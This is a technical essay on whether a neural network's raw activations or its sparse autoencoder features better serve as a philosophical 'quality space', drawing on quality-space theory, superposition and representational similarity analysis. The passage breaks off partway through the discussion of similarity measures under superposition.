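# Sparse autoencoder features or raw activations as the basis of a neural network's quality space

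## Quality spaces, activations and sparse features

A quality space is an arrangement of the qualities a perceiver can sense, such as shades of colour or pitches of tones. Each quality has its own location, and the distance between two locations represents how dissimilar the qualities are, or how easily the perceiver can tell them apart. In a colour space, orange lies between red and yellow and far from turquoise. Psychologists have built such spaces for colour, pitch, taste and odour, and several philosophers now use them to say what a sensory quality is.

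The internal states of an artificial neural network also resemble one another to varying degrees. A photograph of a tomato and a photograph of an orange each produce a long list of numbers inside an image model, and a researcher can measure how close the two lists are. Whether such measurements form a quality space for the network depends partly on which numbers the researcher compares. The researcher can use the raw activations, which are the numbers as the network computes them, or first pass them through a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The two methods can give different results about which inputs are alike.

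### Qualities as locations

Some philosophers think that a quality such as the red of a tomato can be experienced but not described. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, replies that the difficulty comes from trying to describe qualities one at a time. Relations between qualities are easy to describe, and if each quality has a unique set of relations to its neighbours, its location in the quality space is enough to identify it.

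On his account, the relations are fixed by how perception works. A mental quality is the property of a perceptual state that lets its bearer tell one perceptible property from another, so the mental quality involved in seeing red is whatever about the visual state lets a person pick out red things. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014) argue in *Quality-space theory in olfaction* that a creature that can discriminate two properties must be capable of two types of perceptual state, one for each property, and that those states must differ in some psychological respect. In conscious perception, they differ in qualitative character. It is therefore natural to identify mental qualities with the differences that make discrimination possible, so a map of everything the creature can discriminate is also a map of its mental qualities. The match between the two maps is inferred as the best explanation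 rather than checked by comparing them directly.

People also discriminate stimuli that they deny seeing, as when they guess correctly about a degraded image. Young and colleagues conclude that mental qualities can occur without consciousness, and that a further theory must explain what makes a state conscious. Other philosophers reject this, and a few deny that unconscious perception occurs at all. But because the theory separates mental qualities from consciousness, researchers can use it to ask what structure a neural network's discriminations have, and which internal states support them, while leaving open whether any network is conscious.

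### Building a space from just noticeable differences

A quality space is built from just noticeable differences, or JNDs. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person at a given time if the person can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any more similar. Experimenters determine this statistically, counting a viewer as able to tell two colour patches apart if she marks them as different on a set share of trials, sometimes half and sometimes more.

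We can start with a red patch and repeatedly shift it towards yellow, each time by the least amount that the viewer can detect. If the patch is orange after 20 steps and yellow after 40 (the numbers are made up), then orange is 20 steps from both red and yellow, red and yellow are 40 steps apart, and the three colours lie on a line with orange in the middle.

When white is added to red instead, the viewer notices a slightly paler red, then a paler one still, and reaches pink after 15 steps. Pink cannot be on the line from red to yellow, because the colour 15 steps along that line is a reddish orange, which she can easily tell from pink. The space therefore needs another dimension. Young and colleagues describe dimensions as emerging in this way, when the colours on an existing line have further neighbours that do not fit on the line. For colour, the tests yield three dimensions, which correspond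 to hue, saturation and brightness.

If the viewer continues past yellow through green, blue and purple, she returns to red. The hues form a ring even though the wavelengths of light form a line. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, use this case to show that a quality space need not copy any physical ordering of the stimuli. Metamers show this more clearly. They are physically different mixtures of wavelengths that share one location in the quality space because the viewer cannot tell them apart.

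For Rosenthal, the similarity between two mental qualities depends only on how many just noticeable differences (JNDs) separate the corresponding stimuli. The relation that defines the space is therefore very local. Red gets its identity from the barely distinguishable shades around it, and its distance from blue is the number of JNDs between them.

Real discrimination data are messier than the example. A viewer may fail to distinguish patch A from patch B, and B from C, and still distinguish A from C. Whether two patches are just noticeably different may even depend on which one is compared with the other. Rosenthal regards these as ordinary irregularities of fine measurement, and lets each quality occupy a tiny region of the space, so neighbouring qualities can overlap. He concedes that nobody would map a whole sense one JND at a time. The procedure describes what fixes the space in principle.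 In practice, researchers use multidimensional scaling, which computes positions that fit many judgements of the form "this sample is more like that one than like the other".

### Discrimination or judged similarity

Rosenthal does not build the theory itself on such judgements, though that would be much quicker, and his reasons bear directly on what one should measure in a network. An experimenter can control exactly which stimulus a person receives and present it again, but has no such control over the resulting mental quality. The only check on a person's introspective report about that quality is what she can discriminate. Rosenthal also cites colour-matching experiments in which participants were slower and less accurate at matching how colours subjectively looked than at matching the surfaces themselves. In work by the philosopher Diana Raffman, participants judged slightly different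 colours to be identical but registered the difference when matching them, so introspection seems to miss distinctions that perception uses.

Large differences can also be hard to compare. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but Rosenthal doubts that anyone knows how to think about whether red is more like turquoise or more like forest green.

Rosenthal counts the philosopher Austen Clark among those who build on introspective similarity, but the charge needs qualifying. In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark (2000) does hold that a definition of orange should describe its relations to other colours and "mention no stimuli". His reason is that people differ. If several people with normal colour vision are asked to choose the green chip that is neither yellowish nor bluish, each will choose the same chip every time, but they will choose different chips from one another. No list of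 chips can therefore define green for everybody, whereas green's place among the other colours does carry over from person to person. Clark says this structure comes from matching, discriminability and relative similarity among classes of stimuli. So his ban on stimuli is a rule about definitions, and his evidence overlaps a good deal with Rosenthal's. They disagree about whether judgements of relative similarity ("more like this than like that") are reliable enough to serve as a foundation.

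A researcher can test which inputs a network responds to differently, and she can also compute a similarity for every pair of its internal states. These similarities are exact and repeatable, so Rosenthal's complaint about unreliable introspection does not apply to them, but the rest of his argument still applies. On his account, a similarity between two internal states matters only if it bears on what the system can discriminate. A table of similarities between all pairs of states also covers the whole space at once, as the input to multidimensional scaling does, while his own construction needs only comparisons between neighbours.

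### Activations and how to compare them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a numerical value for a given input. The list of values at one layer is the activation vector for that input. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, researchers often take the vector from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

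Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three will do to show how comparison works. Suppose that a layer with three units gives these vectors for three coloured patches:

- dim red: (2, 1, 2)
- bright red: (4, 2, 4)
- orange: (1, 2, 2)

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated by squaring the differences between their corresponding entries, adding the squares and taking the square root. The differences between dim red and orange are 1, −1 and 0, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. The distance between dim red and bright red is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

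Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dim red and bright red have a cosine of 1, because one vector is twice the other. Dim red and orange both have length 3 and their inner product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89.

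The nearest neighbour of dim red is thus bright red by cosine similarity and orange by Euclidean distance. Both calculations are correct, so the similarity of two raw activations depends on the choice of measure. If the layer encodes brightness in the length of the vector, cosine similarity discards it, and whether that is a good idea depends on whether the network uses brightness.

### Superposition

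Another worry about raw activations is that many units respond to several unrelated properties of the input, though some track only one. The usual explanation is superposition, and the standard account of it is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Earlier papers had speculated about superposition, and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks in which they could observe superposition directly.

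The hypothesis is that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

y = Az

Here y is the activation vector, with d entries. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anybody has found it. The list z has n entries, each giving the strength of one feature in the present input. The matrix A has n columns, each giving one feature's direction in activation space. Superposition is the case in which n is larger than d. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, so in superposition some of the feature directions must overlap.

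This way of storing information works well only because most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have much more room than this two-dimensional example suggests.

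*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in two dimensions as its illustration. If the directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart and each has length 1, the inner product of any two is −0.5. For a purely red input, the activation is the red direction itself, so a later unit that measures green by taking the inner product with the green direction gets −0.5 instead of 0. If that unit sets negative values to zero, as the common ReLU function does, the error disappears. But when red and green are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. This interference between features that are active together is why the arrangement depends on sparsity.

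The same overlap affects measured similarity. A purely red input and a purely green input share no features, yet the cosine between their activations is −0.5. Similarity that comes from overlapping directions is called interference, and it would vanish if the feature directions were orthogonal. The inner products between all the feature directions form the Gram matrix, AᵀA, whose off-diagonal entries record the overlaps. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls it the interference matrix and notes that these entries become substantial when a toy model packs many features into few dimensions. Their size in trained networks has to be measured.

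It is less certain how far any of this holds outside toy models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise to real networks. They also had trouble defining a feature. They considered three definitions and worked with one they admitted is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. More recent theory focuses on whether a later computation can recover the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a stored feature as useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite interference, which depends on the decoder. A single linear map that must recover every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* adds that some interpretable features have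 a more complicated geometry than one straight direction. This matters for colour because hue is a ring, and a network might well store it as one.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse mixtures of feature directions, one can try to unmix them. Nobody knows A or z in advance, so the method has to learn a set of directions from the activations alone. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual form of the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation y into a longer list c:

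c = ReLU(Wₑ(y − bₑ) + cₑ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

ŷ = W_d c + b_d

The SAE learns the matrices and the offsets bₑ, cₑ and b_d. The list c is the sparse code. It has m entries, where m is usually much larger than d, and most of them should be zero for any one input. Each entry, together with its column in W_d, is a latent. The columns make up the dictionary, and m is its size.

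During training, the reconstruction loss, ‖y − ŷ‖², penalises any difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. To keep the code sparse, the older method adds a penalty λ‖c‖₁, the sum of the code's values multiplied by a weight λ that the analyst sets. With TopK, the encoder instead keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so the analyst chooses the number of active latents directly.

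The three-colour example shows why the sparsity term is needed. The red, green and blue directions add up to zero, so the activation for red and green together has the code (1, 1, 0), but (2, 2, 1) and infinitely many other codes reconstruct it equally well. The penalty is lower for (1, 1, 0), whose values add up to 2, than for (2, 2, 1), whose values add up to 5. TopK with k = 2 excludes (2, 2, 1) because it allows at most two nonzero values. Unlike TopK, the penalty also shrinks the values that remain nonzero.

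Latents should be distinguished from features, although much of the literature uses "features" for both. A latent is part of the SAE's dictionary and may or may not correspond to a feature of the network. If two features always occur together in the training data, separating them does not improve reconstruction. A larger dictionary may also spread a single concept over several latents, which is called feature splitting. Zhao therefore describes an SAE as a "feature proposal" and warns against treating its dictionary as the unique basis of the network.

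The proposal depends on many choices that the analyst makes and the network under study does not determine. She decides which layer and input positions to study, whether to use the residual stream or the output of a component inside the layer, and which inputs to collect activations from. She also sets the dictionary size and the sparsity parameter (λ or k), and chooses how to normalise the activations, whether the encoder and decoder share weights, and how to handle latents that never become active.

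### Two candidates

The same network and inputs now have two similarity structures. In the toy case, the raw activations for pure red and pure green have a cosine of −0.5, while their ideal sparse codes, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have a cosine of 0. Which structure, if either, is the better candidate for the network's quality space?

If discrimination fixes a quality space, that space cannot be defined by the cosines between raw activations, even though the network computes with those activations, because the cosines can change while every discrimination stays the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a word embedding by an invertible matrix, and undoing the change in the weights that read it, leaves the model identical. The same applies to the three-unit layer above, assuming that later units read it only through such weights. A purple patch at (2, 2, 1) has the same cosine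 with dim red as orange has, 0.89. If we multiply the first unit by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten, every output stays the same, and so does every discrimination. But the cosine with dim red is now 0.998 for purple and 0.985 for orange, so purple is closer to dim red than orange is.

Sparse codes have the same weakness, because the similarity between them depends on how each latent is scaled. If one latent's direction is halved in length and its values are doubled, the decoder rebuilds the same activations, but the similarities between codes can change. For example, the codes (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. Doubling the first latent's values turns them into (2, 1) and (2, 0), which have a cosine of 0.89. Analysts often fix all the directions at a standard length, which is sensible but still a convention. A code can also be too sparse to represent degrees of similarity.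 If each colour activates only its own latent, orange is as far from red as from blue.

Paßler and Doerig raise a difficulty that would remain even if these conventions were settled. Researchers have looked for the brain region whose activity best matches the human colour space, but Paßler and Doerig argue that a match is insufficient unless later processing uses the relations between colours found there. Their example is a neural map in which similar colours produce overlapping patterns of activity. Suppose that the next stage is winner-take-all and passes on only the strongest signal. An experimenter who records from the map will find a detailed colour space, with orange close to red. The rest of the brain receives one distinct signal per colour, all equally different from one another, so the animal's behaviour cannot depend on the similarities that the experimenter measured. A network's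 raw activations can also contain unused structure like this, and an SAE trained on them can reproduce it faithfully.

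## Deciding what would count as a match

The most basic decision to make before testing the two candidates is whether a network must match only the distances in a quality space or its dimensions too. Colour scientists describe a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness. These dimensions might be only a convenient way of labelling positions, like the grid lines on a town map. In that case, a network with the right distances between colours would match all the structure there is. But some dimensions might be psychologically real, so that people treat a difference in brightness as a different sort of difference from one in saturation. A network with the right distances but the wrong dimensions would then be an incomplete match.

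Whether a match depends on distances alone or also on dimensions affects what an SAE can contribute, because its latents are in effect a proposed set of dimensions. If distances alone count, an SAE can improve on raw activations only by improving the distances. If dimensions count too, it might also show which ones the network has.

### When the axes matter

Suppose two stimuli differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another. The Euclidean distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5. The city-block distance is the sum of the two differences, 3 + 4 = 7, which is how far a pedestrian would walk along a grid of streets.

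If the axes are rotated so that one points from the first stimulus to the second, the stimuli stay where they are but now differ by 5 on that axis and by 0 on the other. The Euclidean distance is still 5, but the city-block distance drops from 7 to 5. Rotating the original axes by 45 degrees instead would make the city-block distance about 5.66.

Rotation can also change which of two pairs of stimuli counts as more alike. Suppose a second pair differs by 6 on the first original dimension and not at all on the second. On the original axes, the city-block distance is 7 for the first pair and 6 for the second, so the second pair is more alike. On the rotated axes, the second pair differs by 3.6 and 4.8, which gives a distance of 8.4. The first pair's distance is now 5, so the first pair is more alike. The Euclidean distances are 5 for the first pair and 6 for the second on either set of axes,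 so the first pair is more alike on both.

Cosine similarity, like Euclidean distance, does not change when the axes are rotated. A researcher who uses only these two measures therefore cannot tell whether her axes are the right ones. She would get exactly the same table of similarities if she replaced an SAE's latents with an arbitrary rotation of them in which no single entry meant anything.

An SAE can change Euclidean distances because its encoder is not a rotation. The encoder produces a longer list of numbers and sets most of them to zero, so two inputs with similar activations can have codes that are far apart. If sparse codes fit a dataset better than raw activations do on a Euclidean measure, their distances match the data better. Testing whether the individual latents are the network's own dimensions requires a measure that depends on the choice of axes.

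### Separable and integral dimensions

The psychologists Wendell Garner and Roger Shepard argued that, for people, the right measure depends on the dimensions involved. Two dimensions are separable if a person can easily attend to one and ignore the other, as with the shape and colour of a figure. They are integral if they fuse into a single impression, as the saturation and brightness of a colour do. Algom and Fitousi write in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction* that the accepted definition among psychologists is Garner's, which relies on several tests that should agree. In one test, people sort stimuli by one dimension as fast as they can while the other varies. This variation slows them down if the dimensions are integral and makes little difference if they are separable.

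Another test is which distance measure fits people's judgements of similarity. Their judgements usually fit city-block distance when the dimensions are separable and Euclidean distance when they are integral. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, included this pattern in a general law, under which the probability that a response learned to one stimulus carries over to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. That distance is city-block or Euclidean, depending on how the dimensions are related.

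*Perceptual separability and spatial models* (Hyman and Well, 1968) reports that the same two physical variables combined in different ways depending on how easily people could separate them. The experiment used red patches that varied in brightness and saturation. In one set, each card had a single patch that could vary in both respects. In another set, each card had two patches, the left varying only in brightness and the right only in saturation. Eight participants placed seven cards nearer to or further from a standard card according to how similar they looked to it. Hyman and Well scored the results on an index where a perfectly consistent Euclidean judge would get 0 and a city-block judge 4. The median score was 0.9 for single patches and 4.0 for split ones.

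One participant had noticed that the geometric figures in a parallel condition took only four values on each dimension, and had counted steps. Hyman and Well therefore ran a second experiment with new participants and fewer sessions, in which most participants never saw more than three cards at once. The difference remained but shrank, to 0.4 against 2.7 for the colour cards. The judgements were also noisier, and Hyman and Well concluded that noise moves results towards the Euclidean pattern. A good Euclidean fit can therefore come from noisy data as well as from integral dimensions. Hyman and Well also suspected that the two measures are points on a continuum.

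Shepard (1986) acknowledged in *Discrimination and Generalization in Identification and Classification* that careful tests by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky also appeared to contradict the link between separable dimensions and city-block distance, along with the exponential fall-off.

For colour, at least, distances seem to come first, but even integral dimensions may have more structure than nearness. *The Structure of Integral Dimensions* (Jones and Goldstone, 2013) tested whether an integral space has definite angles or only local similarity. With only local similarity, the space would be like a rubber sheet, where stretching can change the angle between any two lines. Participants learned to sort colours or faces into two categories, which drew their attention to one direction in the space, and then learned new categories that depended on a different direction. Jones and Goldstone chose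 the training stimuli so that the direction perpendicular to the trained one differed from the direction statistically uncorrelated with it. People did best when the new direction was perpendicular, which local similarity alone can't explain.

This is compatible with building a quality space from JNDs, even though each JND is a local relation. Counting JNDs gives lengths, and in a flat space the lengths of a triangle's three sides determine its angles.

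People find it easier to sort colours by brightness or saturation than along a diagonal mixture of the two. Jones and Goldstone take this as evidence that colour space has weakly privileged axes, which earlier researchers had treated as secondary to the holistic representation. They mention similar findings for sound, where Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988), in *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*, tested whether pitch and loudness could be psychologically privileged and still combine integrally. Participants in Jones and Goldstone's experiments also learned new axes in a single session, even for morphed faces, whose axes they could hardly have known beforehand.

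The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors combines the two views by grouping dimensions into domains. The dimensions in a domain are integral with one another and separable from all others. Hue, saturation and brightness, for example, make up the colour domain. *Concept Formation*, a report from Lund University that draws on his work, adds that each dimension has a structure that experiments can reveal. Weight starts at zero and increases, for instance, while hue is circular. In *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions*, Johannesson considers figures that vary in height, tilt, saturation and brightness. He suggests city-block distance for the two shape dimensions and Euclidean distance for the two colour dimensions. This leaves open how to combine the two distances into one overall similarity.

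If people are a guide, then, we should not expect an SAE to find one latent for saturation and another for brightness, and finding some other set of directions that covers the same colours would not be a failure. A code that mixed colour with shape would be a more serious problem, because people can separate those. But a network need not resemble people in this respect. ReLU, for example, acts on each unit separately, so the layer it acts on has axes that matter to the computation whether or not they correspond to anything psychological. It turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), and rotating the vector first changes the result.

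### Sparse and smooth codes

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has proposed a direct link between sparse coding and quality spaces. As Fleming and Shea (2024) describe his view in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, what it is like to have an experience includes experiencing how it resembles other possible experiences. If so, the brain must somehow hold the entire space of similarities, which is far too big for anyone to picture consciously. Lau suggests that the sensory cortex already holds it implicitly, because of two properties of its code.

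One property is sparseness, which means that only a few sensory neurons need to fire to signal a given feature. The set of active neurons then works as an address for that feature. In the extreme case, each neuron would respond to only one thing and have its own label. But many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to various stimuli to different degrees, so the set of active neurons there identifies a feature much less clearly.

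The other property is smoothness, meaning that similar contents have overlapping representations. Suppose that scarlet activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, crimson activates 2, 3 and 4, and blue activates 7, 8 and 9. Scarlet and crimson share two of their three neurons, and neither shares any with blue. A mechanism with access to these addresses could compute that scarlet is much more like crimson than like blue, without a separate record of how similar the colours are.

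A code can be sparse without being smooth. The mantis shrimp appears to have such a code for colour, in which its sensors either detect a given colour or don't, and each colour is its own category. On this interpretation, the shrimp could tell red, purple and green apart, but red would not in any sense be more similar to purple than to green for it.

Smoothness can be defined by distances alone, but sparseness depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 0). Rotating all the codes by 45 degrees changes these values to about (0.71, 0.71), so a code with one active entry now has two, even though the Euclidean distances between codes are unchanged. Anyone who thinks a quality space consists only of distances should therefore regard sparseness as one way of implementing the space, not as part of its structure.

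In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues included the proposal in a list of indicator properties for assessing whether an AI system might be conscious. They labelled it HOT-4 and described it as "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'". HOT stands for higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system in some way represents or monitors it. HOT-4 is one of four indicators drawn from these theories, and how much weight it deserves depends on how plausible one finds them. A system could satisfy HOT-4 without satisfying any other indicator on the list.

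The wording is hard to apply to networks in superposition. An input may contain few features while nearly all the units are active, so the network is sparse in its features and dense in its units. An SAE doesn't settle which of these counts, because the analyst trained its code to be sparse. The sparseness would be evidence about the network only if it showed up in how the network stores and uses its features. Smoothness is more informative here, since the SAE isn't trained to produce it.

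### How much of the space has to match

Fleming and Shea distinguish two claims about quality spaces. The more modest is that a person experiences relations between the qualities present to her at the moment, such as the red of a tomato and the green of its stalk. They compare a single quality to the level of mercury in a thermometer, which belongs to an ordered family of levels but doesn't represent the others. The stronger claim is that the structure of the whole space affects each experience in it. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. The stronger claim implies that if an animal's only possible experience were one flash of light, the flash would have no definite colour for it.

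Theories of consciousness differ in how easily they fit the two claims. Localist theories tie an experience to activity in the brain's sensory areas. Global workspace theories hold that sensory information becomes conscious only once the brain broadcasts it widely, and higher-order theories require some representation of the sensory state. Fleming and Shea think all three can accommodate the modest claim. The stronger claim suits localist theories and "lean" versions of the other two, in which later areas broadcast or tag the sensory content without copying it. It is harder to fit with "full-content" versions, because the later areas would have to reproduce the whole structure of the space and not just the current point.

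These theories differ on what a partial test can show. Suppose a researcher compares 20 shades of red and finds that the network's distances agree with the target. On the modest claim, she has matched part of the quality space, but on the stronger claim she may not have matched even that, because what the reds are depends partly on the greens and blues she left out. Rosenthal's construction is closer to the modest claim in this respect, since he identifies a quality by its barely distinguishable neighbours, though he too wants a map of everything the perceiver can discriminate.

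Fleming and Shea also give an example of why finding the information in a layer isn't enough. Researchers can decode which colour a person is seeing from activity in both V1, an early visual area, and V4, a later one, but the similarities between patterns of activity follow the human colour space only in V4. By analogy, a simple classifier that reads colours off a network's activations shows that the colours are distinguishable there, but it provides little evidence about whether orange is between red and yellow.

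### Points, regions and edges

So far each quality has had a single location. Lee (2021) argues in *Modeling Mental Qualities* that imprecise qualities cannot have one. An object that looks crimson at the centre of your vision may look merely red at the edge, without looking any specific shade of red. No point in colour space represents that quality, because each point is a specific shade.

Lee proposes representing a quality by a region, with smaller regions for more precise qualities. He objects to adding a dimension for precision instead, because an imprecise red would still need one exact value for hue. An added dimension would also rule out an experience that is precise about hue and imprecise about brightness, and it could not show that an imprecise colour and an imprecise sound are alike in being imprecise. Using regions still requires a set of points and distances between them, plus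 a way to measure a region's size and a rule for which regions correspond to possible qualities.

Lee considers a rule that regions must be convex, so that a quality covering two shades also covers every shade between them. *Concept Formation* likewise treats a natural category as a convex region. But what lies between two points depends on the measure of distance. Lee defines a point as between two others if its distances to them add up to the distance from one to the other. For example, the point (3, 0) is 3 units from (0, 0) and 4 units from (3, 4). It lies between them by city-block distance, which puts them 7 units apart, but not by Euclidean distance, which puts them only 5 apart. The shape of a permissible quality can therefore depend on whether the space has privileged axes.

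Lee also concludes that mental qualities and the perceptible properties of objects differ in structure, because only mental qualities can be imprecise. If so, we may not be able to infer a map of a creature's mental qualities from a map of what it can discriminate. Rosenthal accepts the regions but keeps the inference. He holds that a quality's precision in its perceptual role is how finely it lets one discriminate. The most precise qualities pick out a single JND, and less precise ones pick out only a group of JNDs. He allows that precision in how things subjectively appear can differ from precision in perceptual role.

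Rosenthal's version is easier to apply to a network. Lee separates imprecision from noise, and imagines someone who has exactly the same blurry experience each time he looks at a scarlet chip. A network that always computes the same activation vector for the same input would also be free of noise, but its qualities could still be imprecise. Measuring their precision would require finding how large a group of inputs the network treats alike. The activation vector and the sparse code are always single points, so neither represents precision by itself.

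Lee mentions the philosopher Joshua Gert as someone who denies that similarity needs a metric at all. Gert also rejects the claim that a mental quality space is homomorphic to the space of physical properties it helps us discriminate, which roughly means that it preserves their relations. He points out that vision detects relative luminance much better than absolute luminance, and relies heavily on the edges where surfaces meet. A visual system that registered ratios would respond the same way to a patch of luminance 20 beside one of 10 as to a patch of 40 beside one of 20. This would let it cover a wide range of stimuli with a small range of responses, but the responses wouldn't preserve the order of the stimuli.

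Gert's view also simply explains why indiscriminability can fail to be transitive. When patches A and B are side by side, the edge between them may be too faint to see. The same may be true of B and C, while the edge between A and C is strong enough to see. This explanation doesn't require A, B and C to have three overlapping qualities.

Part of the objection fails because, as Lee says, philosophers who posit a shared structure mean the structure of perceptible qualities such as colours, not of physical stimuli such as wavelengths. The ring of hues shows that the two can differ. On the influence of surroundings, Rosenthal replies that a quality space catalogues the qualities a perceiver can have and is not meant to predict which of them a given scene will produce. Careful testing can also avoid effects such as colour contrast. This is a good answer if context disturbs perception only occasionally.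 It is less convincing if vision always works by comparison, because testing a patch in fixed surroundings then removes some of what the system normally uses to discriminate. A neural network may also work by comparison, so it is worth presenting inputs together and in different contexts as well as one at a time.

Tests of the two candidates should therefore meet these criteria:

- The network has to use the distances. Inputs that are close together in the proposed space should be ones that its later computations tend to treat alike.
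- The order of the distances matters more than their exact sizes, because the usual methods of scaling human similarity judgements fix distances only up to some stretching.
- In-between cases must come out in between. A code that separates red, orange and yellow but makes all three equally different has failed.
- A claim about latents, as opposed to distances, needs a measure that changes under rotation. The SAE's code should then do better than random rotations of the same code, with an estimate of how much noise there is in the data.
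- The researcher should state which range of inputs and contexts she tested, and how widely inputs can vary before the network treats them differently.

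## Measuring how superposition distorts raw similarity

Raw activations can fail these tests just because the network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own, and a very small network shows how severe the resulting interference can get.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy network stored five features in two dimensions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If we number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, an input with only feature 1 is, by this measure, somewhat like an input with only feature 2 and nearly the opposite of an input with only feature 3, even though all five features are equally unrelated.

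Combining features distorts raw similarity even more. Feature 2 lies exactly halfway between features 1 and 3, so an input that contains 1 and 3 at full strength has an activation that points along feature 2. Its cosine with an input containing only feature 2 is 1, the highest possible value, even though the two inputs share no features. The combined activation has a length of 0.62, so if feature 2 has a strength of 0.62 instead of 1, the two activations are identical and no later layer can distinguish the inputs. Whether inputs confused in this way can differ in quality is a question for discrimination tests.

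Three directions in two dimensions are less crowded than the pentagon's five. In the red, green and blue example from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, two different mixtures can produce the same activation only if one of them contains all three colours. If at most two colours are ever active, each activation can therefore come from only one mixture. In the pentagon, this is guaranteed only if at most one feature is active.

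Later units can filter out some of the overlap. When only feature 1 is active, a unit that measures feature 2 receives 0.31. Elhage and colleagues point out that a negative bias, which subtracts a fixed amount before the ReLU, can reduce small errors like this to zero. The cosine between raw activations still includes the overlap, so it can overstate how similar two inputs are for the rest of the network. The bias doesn't help when features 1 and 3 are active together, because the unit for feature 2 then receives 0.62, while the units for features 1 and 3 receive only 0.19 each.

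### The Gram matrix

The general case takes one line of algebra. If two inputs have the feature lists z and z′, their activations are Az and Az′, and the inner product of the activations is

(Az)ᵀ(Az′) = zᵀAᵀAz′ = zᵀGz′

where G = AᵀA is the Gram matrix. If every direction has length 1, the diagonal entries of G are all 1 and the result splits into two sums:

zᵀGz′ = Σᵢ zᵢz′ᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Gᵢⱼzᵢz′ⱼ

The first sum comes from features that both inputs contain, and the second is interference. For the pentagon inputs above, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Interference also changes the lengths we divide by to get a cosine. Features 1 and 3 together would have a length of √2, or 1.41, if their directions were orthogonal, but their overlap of −0.81 shrinks it to 0.62. Dividing the total of 0.62 by both inputs' lengths, 0.62 and 1, gives the cosine of 1.

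*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives the Welch–Rankin bound, a lower limit on the size of the largest off-diagonal entry. With n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring signs, must be at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions this is 0.095, whatever the training method. When n is much larger than d, the bound approaches 1/√d, which is also the typical overlap between random directions. That is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096.

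Trained language models seem to roughly follow this pattern. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation into predictions. Across four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. This is only indirect evidence about more abstract features in the middle of a network. In their toy networks, common features had overlaps close to the theoretical minimum while rare ones overlapped more, so 1/√d may be too low for unusual inputs.

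### Two networks with the same features

Neuroscientists often compare two systems using representational similarity analysis, or RSA. They present the same inputs to both systems, compute how similar each system's responses are for every pair of inputs, and correlate the two resulting tables. Since RSA uses only similarities, it seems like a natural way to test whether two networks have the same quality space.

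Suppose two networks store the same five features as pentagons, but the second arranges them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Features that are neighbours in one network are then non-neighbours in the other. Let each input contain one feature, with all five equally common. Two inputs contain the same feature in a fifth of pairs, and both networks give these pairs a cosine of 1. In every other pair, one network gives 0.31 and the other −0.81, for a product of −0.25. The average product over all pairs is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. The average cosine in each network is also 0, so the correlation is exactly 0. Two networks with identical features therefore get the RSA score we would expect from two unrelated systems.

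Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive the general rule. For two networks that encode the same features with Gram matrices Gₐ and G_b, and for a large number of inputs,

RSA ≈ Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²))

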